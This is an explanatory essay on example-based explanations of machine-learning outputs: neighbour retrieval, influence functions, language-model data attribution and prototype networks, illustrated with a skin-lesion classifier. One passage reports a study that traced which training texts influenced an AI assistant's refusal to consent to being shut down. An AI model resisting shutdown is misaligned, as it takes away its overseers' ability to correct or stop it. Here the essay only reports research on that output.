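Using the cosine matters as well as using the gradient, because the plain dot product favors cases with long gradients. For an input whose gradient has length 1, a stored case with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 5, while a much better match with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.9. In the experiments, a few cases with very long gradients repeatedly ranked first, whatever the class of the input. The dot product scored 0.701 on the class test and 0.403 on the subclass test.

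### The soundness objection

Dodge objects to the whole procedure, whichever measure the program uses. He borrows a distinction from Kulesza and colleagues, who call an explanation complete if it contains the whole truth about a system and sound if it contains nothing but the truth. Showing ten neighbours as the explanation of an output implies that the system decides by looking at neighbours, so the explanation is unsound if the system doesn't work that way.

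Such an explanation can also contradict the output it is meant to explain, if most of the cases it shows have a different label. This happened for 16% of test cases in the study that Dodge co-authored on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The cases shown were people whose recorded features exactly matched the defendant's, so a better relevance measure would not have helped.

The output may still be right despite a contradiction of this kind, because a model learns from everybody in the training data and ten exact matches are a small sample. Suppose that 45% of people with a certain set of features reoffend, so that "will not reoffend" is the better bet. In about 26% of random samples of ten such people, six or more will have reoffended. But the contradiction does show that the model didn't take a majority vote among the matches, although the explanation suggested that it did.

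Dodge also likens the practice to "proof by example", a well-known fallacy, but ten cases can be useful evidence without being proof.

### Retrieval from the model's own layers

One reply to Dodge is that neighbours from the network's own layers are at least tied to the network. The company Guide Labs has built Steerling-8B, a language model that retrieves similar training texts for anything it writes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity scores reflect a model's actual representation "by construction" if the retrieval uses the same encoder that feeds the prediction. They say they are claiming similarity, not causation.

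For the last layer, a short calculation supports them. The lesion classifier computes a score w·h + b from the last embedding h, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and it outputs "benign" if the score is above 0. For any two embeddings h and h′,

|(w·h + b) − (w·h′ + b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h − h′‖

If w has length 2 and the patient's score is 3, then the network must also output "benign" for every stored lesion less than 1.5 away. Neighbours chosen by raw pixels have no such simple guarantee. However, the guarantee covers the network's outputs for the stored lesions, while the screen shows their recorded diagnoses. The screen could easily show both, so that the doctor could see which of the ten the network got wrong.

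Nearby lesions must have similar scores, but lesions with the same score can be far apart, because differences at right angles to w don't affect the score. In an embedding with 500 entries, the output depends on only one direction, but the distance depends on all 500 entries. The program could therefore select the ten lesions mainly for their skin tone or the hair across them, even if neither affected the output.

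Madsen and colleagues make much the same criticism of probes, small classifiers trained to read a feature off an embedding. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. They also define a faithful explanation as one that correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word in the input. A list of neighbours makes no such prediction by itself. So retrieval from the last layer can support the claim that the network represents these lesions similarly, but not the claim that it gave this output because of them, and Dodge's objection still applies to the second claim.

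### Different measures choose different cases

The choice of measure would matter less if all reasonable measures chose roughly the same cases. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training texts on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or only the words two texts share. In one comparison, they measured how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two randomly chosen training texts another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

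Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. Between gradient methods and internal-state methods it never reached 65%, although both depend on the model. A developer could therefore explain the same output with quite different cases and truthfully say each time that the cases came from the model. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method gives the most convenient result.

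Plausibility tests can't settle which method to use. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extended the identical class test to language models, using training texts labelled safe or unsafe. It reports that a general-purpose text embedding, GTE-Small, found texts with the matching label more often than either of two methods designed to trace outputs to training data. But GTE-Small's similarity scores don't depend on the weights of the model being explained, so they would fail the randomisation test.

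Another test judges the set of cases and not the method that chose it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, took the loss gradient for an output and tried to rebuild it as a weighted average of the gradients of the texts shown. They compared the squared error with the error from simply guessing zero for every entry:

- For the ten texts that one gradient-based method rated most influential, the error was nearly 200 times larger than for the zero guess.
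- For ten random texts, it was about 1.8 times larger.
- For the ten texts with the most word overlap with the input, it was more than 150 times smaller.

The result for the influential texts is partly due to the scoring rule. The weights must add up to 1, so the average can't easily shrink very long gradients. But the test has some connection to the model's behaviour. When the error was smaller than for the zero guess, the original output tended to be more likely after a single training step on the chosen texts than after one on random texts. A method that ignores the model, such as counting shared words, can therefore still find cases relevant to it. Schoenegger and Roth call relevance in this sense necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

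### Predicting the model's other outputs

Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by "faithful". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that pick out important features of an input. They proved that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that an evaluator first has to decide what an explanation is meant to show about the model. One natural reading of the ten cases in the lesion screen is that the network treats lesions like these in the same way. If so, a doctor who has studied the cases should be better at predicting the network's output for a slightly different lesion.

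Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

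If the observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues applied the score to 18 language models that explained their own answers in words. The questions came from real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, and each related question differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers, and the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But all five observers predicted wrongly after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations.

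The results were worse for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models' explanations did not help observers before the models were trained to explain themselves. After that training, the explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

These experiments tested written explanations, but an evaluator could use the same design for past cases. An observer would see the patient's lesion, the network's output and the ten neighbours, then predict the output for a similar photograph. For a fair comparison, a second observer would see ten randomly chosen lesions with the same kind of information. Otherwise any improvement might come simply from seeing examples rather than from their similarity to the patient's lesion.

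Language models may not be good substitutes for human observers here. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In some conditions the models also received example texts with the classifier's output for each, but these weren't chosen for their similarity to the text in question. In many cases the examples didn't change the models' predictions. On several data sets, models given only the task and the class names correctly predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts.

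Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers mostly classify the text themselves and give their own answer as their prediction. A dermatologist could do the same with the lesion screen by making her own diagnosis and assuming that the network agrees. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra inputs that the model gets wrong, because an observer who ignores the model will fail on exactly those. They also tried replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", but then an explanation could score well just by revealing which class each label stood for. Ten stored lesions with their outputs would reveal that too, so on a test with hidden names the cases could look useful without showing anything about how the network decides.

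## Cases that resemble the input and cases that shaped the output

The lesion screen can lead a doctor to believe both that a stored lesion is like the patient's and that it caused the network to output "benign". The first belief is about how similar two photographs are. The second is a counterfactual claim about training, that the network's output for this patient would have been different, or at least less confident, if the hospital had left that lesion out of the training data.

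Leave-one-out retraining tests the second belief directly. The hospital deletes the lesion's photograph, retrains the network on the other 19,999 and compares the two networks' outputs for the patient. The difference is that lesion's influence. Finding the ten most influential lesions this way would take 20,000 training runs, so researchers usually estimate influence from the network they already have.

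### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed their estimate from statistics. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training cases:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Let θ̂ be the best weights. The gradient of R is zero there, because otherwise a small step downhill would improve them.

Now give one case z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The best weights move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, where the new gradient must be zero:

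∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, then Δ is small too, and the first term is roughly ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of R, which shows how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, and anything multiplied by both ε and Δ is negligible, this leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

In R each case has a weight of 1/n, so deleting z means setting ε = −1/n. The last step goes from the weights to the output. Koh and Liang measured the output by its loss on a test case, which changes by the gradient of that loss times Δ:

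change in test loss after deleting z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, deleting z would make the model worse on the test case, so z was helpful.

Suppose the house-price program has a single weight θ and predicts θ × area, with area in hundreds of square metres and price in hundreds of thousands of dollars. Training on 100 houses gave θ = 3, so the program values a new house of 100 square metres at $300,000. If the loss is ½(price − θ × area)², the gradient for a stored house is −(price − θ × area) × area, and H is the average squared area, which we take to be 2.

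- House A has 100 square metres and sold for $300,000. Its gradient is −(3 − 3) × 1 = 0, so deleting it changes nothing.
- House B has 300 square metres and sold for $1 million, when the program would have predicted $900,000. Its gradient is −(10 − 9) × 3 = −3. Deleting it changes θ by about (1/100) × (1/2) × (−3) = −0.015, which lowers the valuation of the new house by $1,500. Actually retraining without B lowers it by $1,571.

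An estate agent would show the buyer house A, which is the same size as the new house and sold for exactly the predicted price. But house B, which is three times as large, had more influence on that prediction.

### Why a lookalike can have no influence

House A had no influence because the model fitted it perfectly without any adjustment. Something similar happens in classification. For logistic regression with two classes, Koh and Liang's formula makes the size of the influence proportional to

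(1 − p_test) · (1 − p) · |x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x|

where p is the probability that the model gives to the stored case's recorded label, and p_test is the same for the test case. A textbook benign lesion with p = 0.999 has a factor of 0.001. An odd one with p = 0.4 has a factor of 0.6, which is 600 times as large. So the stored lesions that look most like an ordinary mole may hardly matter, while strange or mislabelled ones matter a great deal (and make good targets for anyone who wants to tamper with the training data).

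The Hessian is the other reason that the cases that shaped an output can differ from those that resemble the input. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training cases. Suppose nearly every photograph in the store has the same lighting. Changing the weights that respond to lighting then barely affects the loss on those photographs, so one photograph taken under a blue lamp could determine those weights almost alone. It would then influence the output for other patients with oddly lit photographs, whatever their lesions looked like.

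Duplicates also lower each other's influence. If the store has 50 nearly identical photographs of a common mole, the network can still learn the same thing from the other 49 when one is deleted. Each of the 50 could have an influence close to zero even if deleting all of them would change the output. A low score for one case therefore doesn't show that cases of its kind were unimportant. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) names this kind of redundancy as one thing that makes attribution methods for language models perform worse.

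How closely a training case's influence is related to its resemblance to the input depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, then picked a test picture of a fish that both classified correctly. The first classifier was a support vector machine that compares pictures by the distance between their pixels. Its most influential training pictures were close to the test picture, with nearby fish mostly helping and nearby dogs mostly hurting. For that model, a selection of similar pictures would also have fairly represented the influential ones. The second was a large pretrained network in which they trained only the last layer. Its influential pictures had much less to do with pixel distance, and some of the most helpful ones were of dogs. Presumably these helped by teaching the network to associate "dog" with features that the fish lacked.

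A picture of a dog is an odd explanation for why another picture was classified as a fish. Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test therefore checks whether the example given as an explanation belongs to the same class as the input. Influence functions scored just 0.372 on this test, though it measures only plausibility.

The cases that shaped an output can be very good at exposing a fault in the training data. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of those four had returned, and the model misclassified many other children. The obvious check was to look for a large coefficient on the "child" feature, but this didn't reveal the problem because 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. However, when the training patients were ranked by their influence on the prediction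 for one misclassified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. A doctor who saw that ranking would have good reason to distrust the prediction.

Cases that shaped a model can also differ from the ones an expert would cite. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) computed how much past human-rights judgments influenced models that predict the outcomes of new cases. The highest rank correlation between these influence scores and the precedents the judges had relied on was 0.18. The models predicted outcomes reasonably well, but the more accurate ones didn't necessarily have higher correlations.

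### What the estimate measures in a deep network

The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training has found it. Both assumptions hold for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also got a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network, but they continued training from its existing weights, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

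A deep network usually has many equally good sets of weights, and developers often stop training before it reaches any of them. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The standard fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, a related matrix with no directions of downward curvature, and add a damping constant λ to its diagonal. This makes the calculation possible but changes what the result means.

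Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what it now means. They trained several networks on images of handwritten digits, deleted 20 random training images one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. The figures are correlations with the influence estimate:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response function |
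|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates were nearly useless for predicting the effect of retraining, even when retraining started from the trained weights. But they agreed closely with the last column, which comes from a different procedure. That procedure adjusts the trained network's weights to raise the loss on the deleted image, while penalizing changes to the outputs on the training images and large changes to the weights.

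A high score therefore identifies a case that would matter a lot if someone made the network partly forget it and kept everything else as stable as possible. Bae and colleagues argue that such scores are good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled cases, and I see no reason to doubt this.

 It doesn't entitle the hospital to tell a patient that the network would have called her lesion malignant without a particular stored case.

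Retraining has faults as a standard too. Bae and colleagues point out that if a network's training stopped early, much of the change after retraining comes from training it for longer. Retraining is also noisy, because two runs on the same data can end with different weights. To measure the influence of one lesion properly, the hospital would have to average over many runs with and without it.

The damping constant λ also links influence to the gradient measures used for retrieval. When λ is much larger than the entries of G, G hardly affects the ranking, and the influence score ranks cases in the same order as the plain dot product of their gradients. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this limit to isolate the effect of correcting for curvature, which favours influence specific to one concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

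### Influential texts in language models

Language models learn from far more cases than any lesion classifier, and they have billions of weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the Hessian with little enough computation to study four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. For most outputs, they searched at least 10 million training passages, each 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

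One output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the output but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These share the refusal's theme of wanting to survive but hardly any of its wording, so a search for shared words would have missed them. It would also have missed the English passages that influenced Korean and Turkish versions of the same exchange, an influence that was stronger in the larger models.

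A training passage can also resemble the input and output without having had much influence on the output. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Suppose a model completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". A training passage that names the index before it mentions inflation might look just as relevant to a reader, but would have had almost no influence.

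Each output depended on many passages rather than a few. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages (100,000 of 10 million) held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. Few passages scored above 0.1, and a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 1.1. A list of the ten most influential passages is therefore best read as a sample of what shaped the output.

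Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the response function rather than against retraining. They also studied the models before fine-tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their results are much more relevant to how the model became able to write such a refusal than to why the assistant gave it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. Their more basic objection is that a model's weights can change without its behaviour changing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers deleted or reweighted the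 data.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that works backwards from an output. It trains one copy of the model briefly towards the output and another away from it, then ranks the training texts by how much their loss differs between the two copies. If the training steps are very small, this difference is proportional to the dot product of the gradients, so the method adds new information only when the steps are larger. With steps of any size, the ranking depends on changes to the finished model, and leaving a text out of training from the start could have a different effect.

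### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

Questions of fact allow a cleaner comparison, because it is usually clear whether a passage states the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages, then searched all the passages for the sources of about 5,400 facts. One search used BM25, a standard keyword method that does not use the model. The other used TrackStar, their own influence method, which compares gradients after correcting for curvature and scaling them to length 1.

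They scored each method in two ways. The first was how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. The second was how much the probability of the correct answer rose after they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage.

| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
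| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found did much more to raise the model's probability of giving that fact. Keyword search sometimes picked the wrong passage, which explains at most part of the difference. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

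Some of TrackStar's top-ranked passages look strange. When the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have predicted the city from the name. If so, the passage is a fairly accurate explanation of why the model gave that answer, but very weak evidence that the answer is correct. Other top passages seem to be noise. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

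The extra training step is an imperfect measure of influence because a model that has already learned a fact from a passage may gain little from seeing it again. A small rise therefore doesn't show that the passage was unimportant the first time. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the converse point that the most influential examples in a model's past aren't necessarily the best ones to show it next. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be narrower in today's much larger models.

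In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) came closer to the leave-one-out standard by deleting whole groups of sentences and retraining. For each fact that a small model had learned from Wikipedia, they removed every sentence that named both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. A second model, trained on the remaining text, failed on 261 facts that the first model knew. For those facts, the deleted sentences must have made the difference, at least in that pair of training runs.

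They then looked at which sentences an influence method ranked highest for the same facts. Of the top ten for each fact, only 19% named both things, while 66% named just one. The deletions don't show which kind of sentence taught the model the fact, because the deleted sentences included both kinds. But part of the ranking was clearly an artefact. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling every gradient to length 1. This scaling stops texts with long gradients from dominating the ranking, but it also gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

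The method did better on some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the same construction. Many of the sentences without it were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The models were small and had the same design, and each had only one training run.

To check whether an answer is true, a reader needs a passage from a reliable source that states it, and keyword search is the better way to find one. A developer trying to learn why a model keeps giving a wrong answer needs the passages that influenced it, even if they never mention the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes tests of attribution methods for both goals. Some measure whether a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, and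 others measure whether the method ranks known supporting passages first. Only the retraining tests measure influence, so a good result on the others doesn't show that a method finds the texts that shaped an output.

### Word-for-word matches

The simplest way to connect an output with training data is to look for the same words in both. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the OLMo language models, whose training data are public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

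1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how many keywords they share with the prompt and response.

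The main search takes 4.46 seconds on average for a response of about 450 tokens. It is fast because the tool keeps an alphabetical index of the training data, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. When a language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, so it can show that a striking phrase in a story isn't new. It doesn't show that the model got the phrase from the matching document. If a sentence appears in thousands of documents, the tool displays ten at random, and deleting any one of the thousands would probably not change the output. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

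The first use they suggest is still fact-checking. OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found documents with the same words. The match alone is weak evidence that the claim is true, since a model can repeat a false sentence as easily as a true one. But a user can often open the original web page and judge how reliable it is, and a good source is evidence about the Space Needle whether or not it affected the model.

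The tool also misses sources that don't share the output's exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. For longer snippets, the true source no longer ranked first, though a programmer comparing the two would recognise the same code.

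## Networks that classify by comparison with prototypes

A prototype network stores a fixed set of prototypes, measures how similar each new image is to them, and computes the class from those similarity scores alone. The comparison with past cases is therefore a step in the calculation. When a program instead retrieves similar lesions after the network has produced its output, someone has to show that those lesions are connected to the output.

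The best-known design is ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It compares parts of an image, such as a bird's head or wing, with parts of training images. They trained it to distinguish 200 species of bird. When it identified a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation showed the bird's head next to a woodpecker's head from the training data, with a similarity score of 6.499, and the bird's wing next to a wing from the training data, with a score of 4.392.

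### From patches to an output

An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each patch. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a patch's embedding, and it belongs to one class. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total. For each one, the network finds the squared straight-line distance d² to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity:

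s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when d is 0. Similarity is highest at that point and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Only the most similar patch counts, so the score measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the picture. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a stored head of that species scored 3.954, and a stored head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

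Each class then receives a weighted sum of all the scores. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose a lesion classifier had two prototypes per class, with ε = 0.0001:

| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Benign: smooth border | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Benign: even colour | 1 | 0.69 |
| Malignant: blue-grey area | 0.1 | 2.40 |
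| Malignant: jagged border | 4 | 0.22 |

The two classes score

benign: 4.61 + 0.69 − 0.5 × (2.40 + 0.22) = 3.99

malignant: 2.40 + 0.22 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 0.69) = −0.03

and the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities (softmax) gives "benign" 98%. A doctor could redo this with a calculator. She could also see that the blue-grey area counted against the output, which a row of ten similar lesions wouldn't tell her. The descriptions in the first column are only there to make the example readable, because the network stores numbers and a picture, with no names for the parts.

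The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is malignant because it doesn't look benign". With those weights at exactly zero, the scores in the example are 5.30 for "benign" and 2.62 for "malignant", which gives "benign" a probability of 94%.

### Tying each prototype to a training image

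During most of training, each prototype is a point that can move freely in the embedding space and need not correspond to any photograph. One penalty pulls at least one patch of every training image toward a prototype of the image's class, and another pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a step called projection, which replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest training patch from the same class. After this step, the patch shown to the user is the one the network compares with the input.

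Moving the prototypes could change the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct output stays correct if the prototypes move only a short way and the scores of the two leading classes are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the proof requires a gap of at least about 14 points. The woodpecker's head and wing together scored about 11, so the proof applies only to very confident outputs. In practice, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on the bird photographs than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six base networks.

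Some later designs, including ProtoPFormer, omit projection. ProtoPFormer's developers had found that projection made it less accurate. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) criticise the design in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. Without projection, the training patch nearest to a prototype can be arbitrarily far from it, so a picture of that patch may show little about what the network is comparing.

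### PIP-Net and ProtoViT

ProtoPNet's training pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes, whether or not the images look alike. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cartoons that belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog. A network could learn a single prototype that responds to both, and its matches would baffle a person.

PIP-Net uses contrastive pretraining to try to prevent this. Before learning any classes, the network trains on two versions of each photograph, altered only in ways that people would consider unimportant, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. A second term in the training objective ensures that it uses all the prototypes. The network then gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, and calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of these, with no negative weights.

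Most of the weights end up at zero, so an explanation for a bird photograph involves about 10 prototypes, compared with 2,000 in ProtoPNet's full calculation. Of those 10 or so, 4 are for the predicted species.

To check whether a prototype stood for one thing, Nauta and colleagues took its ten best-matching patches and counted how often they showed the same part of a bird. The average was 92% for PIP-Net and 44% for ProtoPNet. Some of the improvement came from a newer base network, since PIP-Net scored 63% with the older type that ProtoPNet used. PIP-Net has no projection step. Its prototypes are features of the network, illustrated by the patches that activate them most.

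Ma and colleagues' ProtoViT keeps projection but uses a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and computes each square's embedding using the whole image. A prototype consists of up to four neighbouring squares, which can shift relative to each other to fit a bird in a different pose. The similarity score is the sum of the cosines for each square, so with four squares it ranges from −4 to 4. ProtoViT classified birds slightly more accurately than the same transformers without prototypes.

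### What the calculation guarantees

In all three designs the similarity scores produce the output, which answers much of Dodge's soundness objection. But the output depends on the sum of all the scores, and a screen usually shows only the few highest. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two species of penguin. In one image, the strongest match is with a royal penguin's beak, and the royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47. In a second image, the beak has the same score and is still the strongest match, but the emperor penguin's features score higher, and the emperor wins by 137 to 115. If only the strongest match were shown, the explanation for both outputs would be "Because it has a royal penguin's beak."

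Soria and colleagues propose listing enough comparisons to rule out any other output. Part of their method relies on simple geometry. If a patch is 0.1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 3 away from another, the patch must be between 2.9 and 3.1 away from the second. Each displayed comparison therefore limits the possible distances to other prototypes, and an algorithm can keep adding comparisons until no other class is possible. The resulting list may be much longer than a user wants to read. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to other kinds of prototype network.

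A prototype is also weak evidence. It is a single training patch, and the doctor can't tell from a similarity score of 4.61 how many lesions with similar patches turned out to be benign.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the steps after an ordinary deep network has turned the image into embeddings. Those steps don't ensure that two patches with similar embeddings look similar to a person.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

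Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, found this gap in an older design that compares whole images of handwritten digits. For a normal image of a 2, the nearest prototype was another 2. After they altered the image slightly, the nearest prototype was a 0, but the network still output "2". The nearest prototype and the output could differ because the output depended on a weighted sum of the distances to all 15 prototypes.

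In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They found patches that the network scored as similar but that look different to a person, and the reverse.

In the first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues altered a photograph of a bird by adding noise too faint for people to see. Before the change, ProtoPNet matched a stored picture of a bird's head with the head in the photograph. Afterward, it matched the stored head with the bird's stomach, even more strongly than it had with the head, and still named the right species. The researchers tried to move each of the five best matches to the wrong place in 200 photographs, and succeeded with at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs.

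The second experiment tested a fault that could easily arise by accident. The researchers trained ProtoPNet on photographs after applying heavy JPEG compression to those of half the species, which left marks that people barely notice. The network classified 80% of the test photographs correctly when they were compressed in the same way. Without compression, its accuracy dropped to 45% and the similarity scores of the leading prototypes fell sharply.

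The network had evidently learned to use the compression marks, but its explanations showed heads and wings. The same could happen in a hospital if most of its melanoma photographs came from a clinic that compressed its files. The doctor would see a plausible match between the borders of two lesions and could not tell that the compression was responsible for it.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered images (adversarial training) reduced the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. The remedy for the second problem, compressing random training images of every species, worked better. Accuracy was 75% on compressed test photographs and 76% on uncompressed ones, and the similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely steady.

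### Recognising birds by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether the prototypes need to have anything to do with the task. They took ProtoViT models trained on 200 bird species and replaced the prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. In a milder version, the new patches came from 13 bird species that were not among the 200. The table gives accuracy on the original task, after some further training:

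| Base network | Original bird prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Comparing birds with cars lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points with the best base network. One of the altered models identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The model also matched blue birds with blue cars and red birds with red cars.

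A likely reason is that the final weights can work with almost any reference points, if there are enough of them and they are well spread out. A navigator can plot a ship's position from its distances to three lighthouses, even though the ship doesn't look like a lighthouse. ProtoViT has 2,000 reference points.

The explanation from the altered model is faithful in one sense, since the headlight does contribute to the score. A user shown a whole car would also notice the problem at once, although Baniecki and Biecek point out that a small patch of a car might escape notice. The implication for unaltered models is more worrying. If an eye can match a headlight, two eyes may match only because both are dark and round with a bright spot. The user will assume that the network has recognised an eye, but the network's high accuracy does not confirm this.

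### A skin-lesion model with a hidden cause

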